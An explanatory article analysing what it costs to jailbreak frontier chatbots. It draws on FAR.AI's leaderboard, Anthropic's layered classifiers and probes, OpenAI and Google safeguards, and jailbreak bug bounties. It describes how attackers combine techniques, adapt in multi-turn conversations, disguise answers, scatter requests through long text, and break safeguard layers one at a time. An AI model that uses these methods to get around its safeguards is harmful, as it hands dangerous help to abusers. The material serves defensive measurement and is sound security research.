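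The curves also show that the safer of two models can depend on the attacker's compute budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. When a second model rewrote the requests, the original was harder to break on a small budget and the safety-trained version was harder on a large one. The extra training made the model much weaker against the gradient-based attack, which never reached 50% on the original but did so on the safety-trained version with 189 TFLOPs. This matters little to an attacker who has templates, because they took the least compute of the attacks tested on both models. Safety training raised the compute they needed by about 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. The compute needed to break the safety-trained version also differed about fivefold between categories of harm, with cybercrime requests taking much less than harassment requests.

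### FAR.AI's three-stage test

Researchers can count operations on open models because they run those models themselves. For commercial models they mostly see just the API charges, so FAR.AI's leaderboard uses those charges as the cost of an attack.

Timm and colleagues began with 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer picked another 500 by hand. The 1,500 candidates stayed the same throughout the test, whatever the models replied.

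Trying every candidate on all 360 requests for four models would have taken about 2.2 million queries, so FAR.AI tested in three stages. The first stage tested each candidate on eight requests in each of five domains, and a candidate advanced in any domain where it worked on at least four. The second stage used 24 new requests per domain, and a candidate again had to work on at least half. Candidates that passed both stages in a domain were tested on all 72 of its requests and counted as universal there if they worked on at least 75%. The first stage took about 240,000 queries and eliminated nearly all the weak candidates. A candidate that works on 10% of requests passes an eight-request screen about once in 200 times, while one that works on 75% fails it less than 3% of the time.

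Of the 1,000 random candidates, 63 were universal in at least one domain for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, and 18 were for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 that the red teamer chose, 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini. The red teamer's choices succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and about 26 times as often on Gemini. None of the 1,500 was universal in any domain for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

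### The dollar formula

FAR.AI's formula estimates what an attacker would spend to find a single universal jailbreak in one domain. It describes an attacker who takes random candidates one at a time, screens each on eight requests, and gives a full test to those that work on at least half. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes the full test. With FAR.AI's standard settings, the cost is

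$$c \times (8 + 95s) \times \frac{V}{W} \times R.$$

The price per attempt, *c*, is the average API charge for one query, calculated from the number of tokens and the company's price list.

The term 8 + 95*s* is the average number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets eight attempts. The share *s* of candidates that pass the screen get another 95, for a total of 103. A tester needs 103 attempts to distinguish a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests from one that works on 85%, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one.

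The pool has *V* candidates, and the attacker can expect *W* of them to pass both tests, so the attacker goes through *V*/*W* candidates before finding one that works. FAR.AI calculates *W* by adding up each candidate's chance of passing. It counts a candidate as never working if it worked on half the requests or fewer, and as always working if it worked on 90% or more.

*R* corrects for near-duplicates. Ten successful candidates may be one idea in ten wordings, so FAR.AI compares which techniques each pair has in common. For ten equally successful candidates, *R* is 1 if they share nothing distinctive, which leaves the price unchanged, and 10 if they are identical, which makes the price ten times as high.

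In an example with invented figures, each attempt costs 2 cents and 10% of candidates pass the screen. The average candidate then takes 17.5 attempts and costs 35 cents. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the search costs $17.50, and if *R* is 2, the final price is $35. An attacker who skipped the screen and gave every candidate the full 103 attempts would pay $206.

The correction for duplicates doesn't quite fit the attacker the formula describes. Someone who draws at random from a pool with ten working candidates in a thousand will need the same number of tries on average whether or not the ten are similar. The correction makes more sense for attackers whose own pool differs from FAR.AI's, since they might not have the one idea that works. It also reflects how easily a developer could repair the model, because fixing a single weakness might stop all ten if they are similar.

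Timm and colleagues varied the settings to see how much each affected the attack cost. Screening had the largest effect. For the median domain, breaking Grok 4.5 cost $925 without a screen, $164 with the standard one and $122 with a screen of only three requests. The four models ranked in the same order by cost under every setting.

Counterintuitively, raising the success rate required of a universal jailbreak lowers the modeled price, because a high success rate takes fewer attempts to confirm. By FAR.AI's formula, an attacker needs 142 attempts to confirm a jailbreak at a 60% threshold, but only 25 at 90%. Much of the modeled price is therefore the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. An attacker willing to use one that has worked on six requests out of eight would pay less.

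### Average prices and modeled prices

The best-known figures from the leaderboard, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are simple averages and don't come from this formula. Each is the amount FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying each average by that number gives a total search cost of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* correctly describes the figures as API credits per jailbreak found. Someone who wants one particular kind of jailbreak can't use these averages to work out how much to budget.

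The formula gives the expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak in a chosen domain, which is closer to what an attacker would want to know. The table lists this modeled cost for an attacker who screens candidates and for one who runs the full test on every candidate.

| Model and attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with screening | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
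| Grok 4.5, without screening | $719 | >$14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without screening | $3,300 | >$14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5, either way | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, either way | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

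The weakest domain can differ depending on which kind of price is used. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at an average of $24 per jailbreak found, but by the modeled prices cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. Many of the jailbreaks found there may have been near-duplicates or barely reliable enough to count, which would lower the average price but not the modeled one. The announcement also wrongly states that $58 was enough for an attack that worked across every domain. A jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to count.

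Neither Grok nor Gemini yielded a universal jailbreak in biology. One reason may be that the companies' systems block most biology requests before the model writes anything. In a separate test, FAR.AI sent the same requests without a jailbreak, and these systems blocked more than 80% of the biology requests to Grok and more than 97% of those to Gemini, but none of the cyber requests. The same model can therefore cost $102 to break in one domain and resist the whole search in another. A single price per model hides this difference, which matters a great deal to an attacker with a particular goal. The biology results are less reliable, however, because FAR.AI's graders missed more successes in biology than in any other domain.

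### Pricing a model that didn't break

The ">$14,200" entries are censored estimates, which are lower bounds reported because the search ended before anything worked. FAR.AI knows that finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costs more than $14,200, but not whether it costs slightly more or many times more. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), puts the cost "above $14,200 and rising", which makes the bound sound like a measured price.

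The bound comes from a shortcut in statistics called the rule of three. If each candidate has a probability *p* of working, the chance that 1,000 random candidates all fail is

$$(1-p)^{1000}.$$

This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, the search would have found at least one success more than 95% of the time. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.3%. In general, after *n* attempts with no successes, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*.

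A rate of 0.3% is lower than it sounds reassuring. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 candidates still has a chance of

$$1 - 0.997^{100} \approx 26\%$$

of finding one that works. The true rate could also be far lower, or zero, and then no amount of searching in this pool would help.

At this rate of 0.3%, an attacker goes through about 333 candidates on average, so $14,200 comes to about $43 per candidate. A hundred candidates would cost about $4,300, and the attacker would have a 26% chance of finishing for that or less. The chance of finishing for $14,200 or less would be about 63%. Timm and colleagues can therefore be 95% confident that the average cost is at least $14,200, but not, as they write, that an attacker would have to spend at least that much.

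The bound also seems to describe an inefficient attacker. It is $14,200 with or without screening, although screening should save the most money on a model that rejects nearly everything. By FAR.AI's formula, if almost every candidate fails the screen, the attacker pays for 8 attempts per candidate instead of 103, which would reduce the bound to about $1,100. The two strong models would still cost more to break than Grok or Gemini in any domain where those two broke, but 2 to 11 times as much instead of 24 to 139 times. The bound is the same for all four models even though their makers charge different prices, so FAR.AI appears to have used a common price per attempt.

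The rule of three also assumes that the attacker draws from the same pool as the tester, so it doesn't cover someone with a technique outside FAR.AI's 67. The 500 candidates that the red teamer picked by hand aren't a random sample, so the rule doesn't apply to them, but their failure is still good evidence. Candidates chosen in the same way worked far more often than random ones on Grok and Gemini, and they never worked on the other two models.

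### What the prices leave out

FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks. Methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers would have cost too much to run for every candidate and request. But Timm and colleagues note that these adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. FAR.AI's Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. An attacker who can adapt could therefore break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than the leaderboard's bound.

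Adaptive attacks might also change the ranking, which stayed the same when FAR.AI varied its settings. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco, a networking company, tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker adapts to each reply. The two methods produced different rankings. The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high success rate with single prompts but the lowest of all in conversation, at about 8%. An attacker can choose either method, so the low rate in conversation does little to protect Nova 2 Lite. Cisco tested different models with different attacks from FAR.AI's, so its results don't show that FAR.AI's ranking is wrong, but they do show that a ranking based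 on one kind of attack may not hold for another.

The prices are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, including its collection of techniques, the program that combines them and the automated graders that detect successful attacks. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else, the figures are useful for comparing models but aren't absolute prices. An attacker without the tools would have to build similar ones or test by hand. But FAR.AI says that some of the techniques that worked can be found online in about fifteen minutes, so building a cruder version might not take long.

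Finally, none of the prices includes labor. At $100 an hour, 35 minutes of an engineer's time costs as much as the $58 in API charges for a Grok jailbreak, so for the weaker models wages could easily exceed the API charges. Leaving out labor matters most when comparing a random search with an expert's. The red teamer's 500 candidates produced far more jailbreaks per API dollar than random ones would have, but the price excludes the years of experience behind those choices, and expertise is what many attackers find hardest to get.

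## How layered classifiers raise the cost

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that withstood FAR.AI's whole search, both combine refusal training with separate classifiers. Anthropic's papers on its Constitutional Classifiers explain how such a system works, how much each part stops and what it costs to run.

### One request through the 2025 system

Suppose the restaurant uses Anthropic's method to protect its mustard recipe. The developer starts by writing two lists in plain English. One describes what the chatbot must not reveal, such as the recipe's quantities and soaking times. The other describes similar content it may share, such as allergy information and the history of mustard. Anthropic calls these lists a constitution. Its published example, on chemical weapons, forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of household products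 and high-school chemistry.

A helpful-only model turns the lists into training data by writing questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any refusals. Augmentation then makes altered copies of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it or rewriting it in the style of a known jailbreak. Each copy keeps the original's label, so the classifier learns that translating or rewording a text doesn't change whether it is harmful. Anthropic also adds ordinary harmless questions from contractors, and for its prototype it had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones. When somebody discovers a new kind of attack, the developer can revise the lists and generate new data instead of collecting examples by hand.

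The list of permitted content also makes the system harder to break. Anthropic sets the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false alarms below a fixed limit. A classifier that can tell the history of mustard gas from the recipe raises fewer false alarms, so it can have a stricter threshold. Including synthetic examples of harmless content improved robustness by more than 40%.

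Suppose a customer asks for the recipe. The input classifier, a language model with extra training for this task, reads the whole message and estimates the probability that it is harmful. If the estimate is above the threshold, the system blocks the message before it reaches the chatbot. Anthropic also trains this classifier to block any attempt to set up a coded conversation, whatever the code is for, because the output classifier might not be able to read a coded answer.

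If the message gets through, the chatbot may still refuse. If it answers, the output classifier updates its estimate after every token. Suppose its threshold is 60%. After "Our mustard starts with" the estimate might be 5%, after "brown seeds soaked for" 40%, and after the number of hours 70%, so the system stops the answer. The customer keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen.

If the output classifier stops an answer too late, the user may already have seen harmful text. Anthropic tested for this with 10,000 attacks, and the system blocked 96.7% of them. In 117 cases (1.17%), the text shown before the classifier stopped the answer was already harmful.

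### Training a classifier to judge unfinished answers

The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. Anthropic trains it to predict, from each opening portion of an answer, whether the whole answer will be harmful. For an answer of *T* tokens, the training loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{BCE}(y, p_t).$$

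Here *y* is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $p_t$ is the classifier's estimate, after *t* tokens, of the probability that the answer will be harmful. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalizes wrong estimates, and the penalty grows steeply as they become more confident. On a harmful answer, an estimate of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss and an estimate of 10% adds 2.30. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. Including it stops the classifier from drifting too far from its original language training, and λ sets how much it counts.

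During use, a single high estimate stops the answer permanently, so the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. But training on the highest estimate alone can be unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token at a time. Anthropic therefore starts by training on each token's own estimate and gradually shifts to the highest estimate so far, completing the shift three quarters of the way through training.

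### What each layer stopped

To see how much each part contributes, Anthropic ran a random 10% of the prompts from the bug bounty described in its 2025 paper against four versions of the system. An attack counted as successful if the answer met the half-detail standard.

| Safeguards in place | Attack success rate | Share of remaining attacks that the added layer stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | 16% | |
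| Refusal training | 14% | 13% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | 86% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 75% |

The output classifier lowered the attack success rate by only 1.5 percentage points, but it blocked about three quarters of the attacks that had got past the input classifier. An attacker who tries such prompts at random needs an average of 7 attempts per success against refusal training alone, 50 when the input classifier is added, and 200 with both classifiers.

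The 16% success rate against a model with no safeguards looks oddly low. Anthropic thinks this is probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the classifiers, so even a fully cooperative model often left out the harmful detail. Someone attacking a model with only refusal training could ask more directly and would probably succeed more than 14% of the time, so the test probably understates how much the classifiers add.

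A second test avoids this problem by using only prompts that had worked on a helpful-only model. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons and tried them on an improved version of the system. Anthropic reports that 86% succeeded against Claude with refusal training alone and 4.4% with the classifiers added, about a twentyfold reduction. But these prompts were fixed in advance, whereas the bounty's participants could adapt when blocked.

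### When layers multiply an attacker's work

Suppose two classifiers each let through 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, and an attacker needs 100 attempts on average instead of 10. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second classifier adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for the share of attacks that pass both layers:

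$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of attacks that each layer lets through on its own, and ρ is the correlation between the layers' failures. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 means that 5.5% of attacks pass both layers, so the attacker needs about 18 attempts, compared with 10 for a single layer and 100 for two layers that fail independently.

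Classifiers can acquire the same blind spots from shared training. Anthropic trained both of its 2025 classifiers from the same written rules, so a dangerous topic missing from the rules could get past both. In the component test, the output classifier still stopped most of the attacks that the input classifier missed, so their failures on those prompts did not fully overlap. But an attacker who knows about both classifiers will look for prompts that they both miss.

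Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak refusal training. Their automated attack evolved prompts over 30 generations and could take each safeguard into account. Without a safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of attempts. An eight-billion-parameter classifier that screened both prompts and answers cut this to 3%. Another safeguard, which gives the model several slightly scrambled copies of a prompt and compares its replies, cut it to 65%. The other five made no clear difference.

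All seven together let through 2.3% of attacks, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 3% for the strong classifier alone. Without that classifier, the other six let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. Testing each of the six separately and counting the requests on which they all failed would have predicted 47%, so combining them gave less than half the expected improvement.

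Most of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was in place. Resemblance between the safeguards was not clearly a cause. Two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. An additional layer may therefore help least with the requests that the main model answers most readily, unless that layer is strong by itself.

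These results come from small, older models, and most of the safeguards blocked hardly any of the attacks, so they are weak evidence of how two strong classifiers would combine. They do show that the number of layers is a poor guide to the cost of an attack. Even the strong classifier's result depended on the method of attack. When a second language model rewrote the requests, 19% got through instead of 3%, even though this method used about a thirtieth of the search budget.

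Feedback can also stop layers from multiplying an attacker's work. A lock with two dials of 100 positions each has 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, a burglar can solve them separately and needs at most 200 tries. Similarly, an attacker who can tell which of two classifiers blocked a request can work on them one at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier work in which attackers defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence.

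A developer can make it harder for attackers to tell which layer blocked a request by always giving the same refusal. This is difficult when an output classifier stops answers partway through, because the partial answer shows that the request got past the input classifier. Withholding every answer until the check is complete would hide this, but it would make all users wait.

### The defender's bill

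Classifiers also have drawbacks for the developer and its users, mainly refusals of harmless requests and extra computing. The prototype in Anthropic's bug bounty would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic had set the prototype's thresholds for robustness and knew it couldn't deploy the system in that form.

The later version from the same paper, which guarded only against chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The increase wasn't statistically significant. The fall from 44% to 0.38% exaggerates the improvement because the prototype also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An improved version with the prototype's broader rules had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. That is still a large improvement, but the bounty's participants had attacked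 the prototype, not its less intrusive successors. Anthropic later ran a week-long public challenge on a chemical-weapons version.

Average rates also don't show who gets refused. On everyday chemistry questions from users, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On a set of hard chemistry questions written for experts, the classifiers wrongly blocked 26%, compared with 1.5% on an easier set. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem seems to be that small classifiers aren't capable enough at advanced chemistry.

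Adding layers can cause more false refusals than testing each layer separately would suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their seven safeguards 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The model alone refused 8. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 prompts were refused with at least one of them, but the full stack refused 83. The extra refusals occurred because some safeguards change what the model reads or writes, which alters how it responds and what the other safeguards check. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts chosen to provoke false refusals, the stack refused 398. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer such prompts, but a safeguard that adds little protection can still add many false refusals.

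Running Claude with Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers took 23.7% more computing than running Claude alone. The input classifier, which reads what users send, used nearly all of the extra computing. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, the average input was about 19,300 tokens, because users often attach documents or code, and the average answer was about 600. The input classifier therefore read about 97% of the tokens, and the two classifiers were the same size. Simply instructing a larger Claude model to act as the classifier would have used more computing, refused more harmless requests and stopped fewer attacks.

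### Reading the whole exchange

The output classifier in this arrangement never sees the question, a weakness that Anthropic's 2026 paper addresses. If a customer asks whether the mustard seeds soak for twelve hours and the chatbot answers "Yes", the answer looks harmless by itself. Anthropic found that attackers could exploit this weakness by getting the model to disguise its answers. Other attackers got past the input classifier by scattering a request through a longer text.

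The new system replaces both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the user's message, then checks the answer in the context of that message as the model writes it. A disguised answer is easier to recognize alongside the instructions that produced it. In Anthropic's tests, red teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about half as often per query as in the older pair. However, the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing, because a larger model now had to process the answers as well.

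### Checking cheaply first

To reduce computation, Anthropic put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the large classifier, which determines whether to block them. Because a false alarm at the first stage leads only to another check, Anthropic can make that stage very sensitive without refusing many harmless requests.

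The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the second check. If checking everything with the large classifier costs 100 units, the two stages together cost

$$33 + 0.10 \times 100 = 43$$

units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of the total. With a newer, more efficient large classifier and other engineering improvements, the two-stage system used 5.4 times less computing than the original exchange classifier. Most of what remained was the cost of having a separate model read everything, even a small one.

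The final version avoids this by replacing the small classifier with a linear probe. A language model computes large sets of numbers, called activations, as it processes each token. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. The main model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In Anthropic's example, which uses Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter classifier would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

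The simplest way to train such a probe has a flaw that matters for unfinished answers. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless sentence and only one goes on to reveal the recipe. A loss that counts every token equally pushes the probe towards an estimate of 50% on the shared sentence, although nothing harmful has appeared yet. Anthropic instead gives the token at position *t* a weight proportional to

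$$e^{\bar z_t/\tau},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens and τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. With τ = 1, a token scored +3 counts about 400 times as much as one scored −3. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless and raise its score only when the recipe appears. A confident false alarm on a harmless answer gets a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because a false alarm can interrupt the answer. Averaging over 16 tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering an alarm.

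When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate large classifier and bases its decision on a combined score that weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that ended on January 1, 2026, about 5.5% of traffic needed this second check.

### The 40-fold saving and the 0.05% refusal rate

Anthropic compares the final system with its three predecessors. The computing column sets the older pair of input and output classifiers at 100.

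| System | Computing | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

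The 40-fold saving in the paper's summary is compared with the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. Compared with the older pair, the saving is about 29-fold. If that pair still added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the final system would add less than 1%.

The final system refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% from 2025, but its newer implementation of the older pair refused only 0.073%. Compared with that implementation, refusals fell by about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. The evidence that the final system uses less computing is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it refuses fewer requests.

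The evidence for greater robustness is weaker still, because it rests on few successful attacks. Even if the final system and the older pair were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities in the final system, given its share of the queries. The target questions, rewards and guarded model also changed between tests. The data do suggest that Anthropic drastically cut the safeguard's computing without making it easier to break.

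### Do probes fail on different attacks?

The probe also helps because its mistakes differ from those of a separate classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, its scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. Anthropic chose the weights for each combination on the same data it used to compare them, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

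Different kinds of classifier can complement each other even when neither uses activations. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared a simple statistical classifier that runs on an ordinary processor with a neural network that needs a graphics processor. On one test set, only 23% of their errors overlapped.

An adaptive attacker may be able to remove this advantage. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a probe on Vicuna's middle layer caught 89% of harmful requests in their plain form but none of the prompts the automated attack had optimized against it. The attack had changed the wording until the probe's score fell into the normal range for harmless prompts. On Llama 2, a model with stronger refusal training, a similar probe still caught 49% of the optimized prompts.

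The main difference from Anthropic's setting is what the attacker knows. Alotaibi and Ahmed could check every candidate prompt against the probe they attacked, while a user of Claude sees only whether the system blocks an exchange. Anthropic's probe also uses every layer of a much larger model, and its training data included jailbreaks. How much a probe adds to the cost of an attack therefore depends partly on whether the attacker can learn its score or practice on a similar model.

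### Layered systems at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI adopted a two-stage design in 2025 for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. According to Anthropic's 2026 paper, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic, such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines the conversations that are. A student's homework question about cells would go to the second stage just as a request about a pathogen would. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of a harmful exchange, which should send fewer harmless biology questions to the second stage but gives the first classifier a harder task. An attacker has to hide the subject entirely to get past OpenAI's first stage, but may only need to make the request seem innocent to get past Anthropic's.

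In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes three layers against cyber abuse: refusal training, classifiers around the model, and later detection that can lead to action against abusers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that work on the model's activations, as Anthropic had done. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company strengthened its protections again for GPT-6 Astra, which can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

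*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now guarding Gemini against cyber misuse. The experiments covered only what users send, not the model's answers. The two-stage version lets a request through if the probe's score is low, flags it if the score is high, and sends anything in between to a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Anthropic's final system, by contrast, a high probe score always leads to a second check. Google's combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in the error rates was large.

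A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Kramár and colleagues instead had the probe average over ten tokens at a time and take the highest result. The version they selected missed only 3% of these attacks, even though they had trained it on short prompts.

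When another language model rewrote cyberattack requests as stories, the selected probe still missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Google's overall error score barely reflects these misses because it weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. That weighting makes sense for a product in which nearly all requests are harmless, but a good score doesn't mean the system is hard to break. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

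It is also unclear how widely Google uses these probes. Google describes them as running in "user-facing instances of Gemini", yet in FAR.AI's tests, its system blocked none of the plain cyber requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The probes may not have covered the service FAR.AI used, or they may trigger a response other than an immediate block.

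## What bug bounties and public challenges measured

Testing a classifier against known attacks shows how many of them it stops, but not how long someone would take to invent a new one. To find that out, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered outsiders money for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic has published how long people searched in several of these programs, what they found and how much it paid them. OpenAI has published the terms of its offers but apparently no results.

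### How a reward can price a flaw

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. He argued that a company can estimate upper and lower limits on this cost by using rewards to buy flaws.

A single sale can set an upper limit on the cost of breaking a safeguard. Suppose a rival offers $20,000 for a method of extracting the restaurant's secret recipes from its chatbot, and a tester sells it one. If the tester would have sold it to a thief for the same price, breaking the chatbot costs at most $20,000. But many testers wouldn't sell to a thief, and others would charge a thief more because of the legal risk.

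Establishing a lower limit takes much more work. The restaurant would have to pay the reward for every distinct flaw, repair each one and continue until the reports stopped. By then, anyone who could find a flaw for less than the reward would have had good reason to find it and sell it to the restaurant rather than to a thief offering less. The restaurant could then claim that breaking its chatbot costs at least as much as the reward. Schechter suggested starting with a small reward and raising it over time to avoid overpaying for easy flaws. A tester who waited for a larger reward would risk someone else reporting the same flaw first.

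Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, analyzed this scheme as an auction in which many testers compete to sell to one buyer. He noted that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because it also reflects the testers' transaction costs and risk. For example, suppose a tester values their time at $100 an hour and has an even chance of finding a flaw in 50 hours. Each search costs $5,000 and half of them fail, so a flaw costs $10,000 on average. But a cautious tester may not want to risk 50 hours of unpaid work, even for $15,000. A reward of that size could then go unclaimed, even though it is 50% more than the average cost of finding a flaw.

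Ozment also pointed out that a company won't hear about flaws that would sell on the black market for more than the reward, or that the finder would rather exploit. The scheme relies on a trusted third party to check reports, rank their severity and make sure testers get paid, because the company can save money by rejecting or downgrading claims.

Bounties for jailbreaks differ from this scheme. Most are open only to invited participants, many run for a limited time, and the developer usually judges the reports. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the rules for its current program, reserves the company's right to decide which jailbreaks qualify at its "sole criteria and discretion". An unclaimed reward in such a program is therefore much weaker evidence of a lower limit on the cost of a jailbreak than it would be in Schechter's scheme.

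### The 2024 program

Anthropic tested the prototype of its classifiers in 2024 through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including university professors, experienced red-teaming contractors and motivated newcomers. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Anthropic told participants how the system was built and paid them according to how many of the ten questions they got the model to answer.

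Over two months, participants submitted 113 reports, none of which showed the system answering all ten questions. The company paid out $95,000, nearly $3,000 of it for answering a survey and the rest for partial breaks of the system.

Anthropic estimated how long participants had worked by dividing the usage logs into short, equal periods and counting those in which each person had used the system. This method misses time spent planning an attack or practicing on another model, so Anthropic calibrated the estimate with the survey, which asked participants how many hours they had worked and paid $50 per response regardless of the answer. The result was 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 per active participant. Anthropic warns that people may have overstated their hours, which would make the safeguard look harder to break than it was.

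### The February 2025 demo

The public demo ran from February 3 to February 10, 2025, and was open to anyone. It had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and participants had to pass them in order. Anthropic offered no prize at first. On the third day, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

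Anthropic's main figures cover the 339 participants who passed at least one level. They had more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days.

Anthropic judged that only the team had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another method borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and make substantial changes for some of the others. The other two participants also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid all four a total of $55,000.

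By Schechter's reasoning, the $20,000 prize sets an upper limit on the cost of breaking this version of the system. The limit is approximate because the prize paid for the participants' work but not for the free access and automatic grading that Anthropic supplied. The $15,000 that nobody earned in 2024 doesn't set a lower limit for the prototype, because Anthropic had restricted who could take part, and people who thought they had little chance of full success could still earn money from partial successes.

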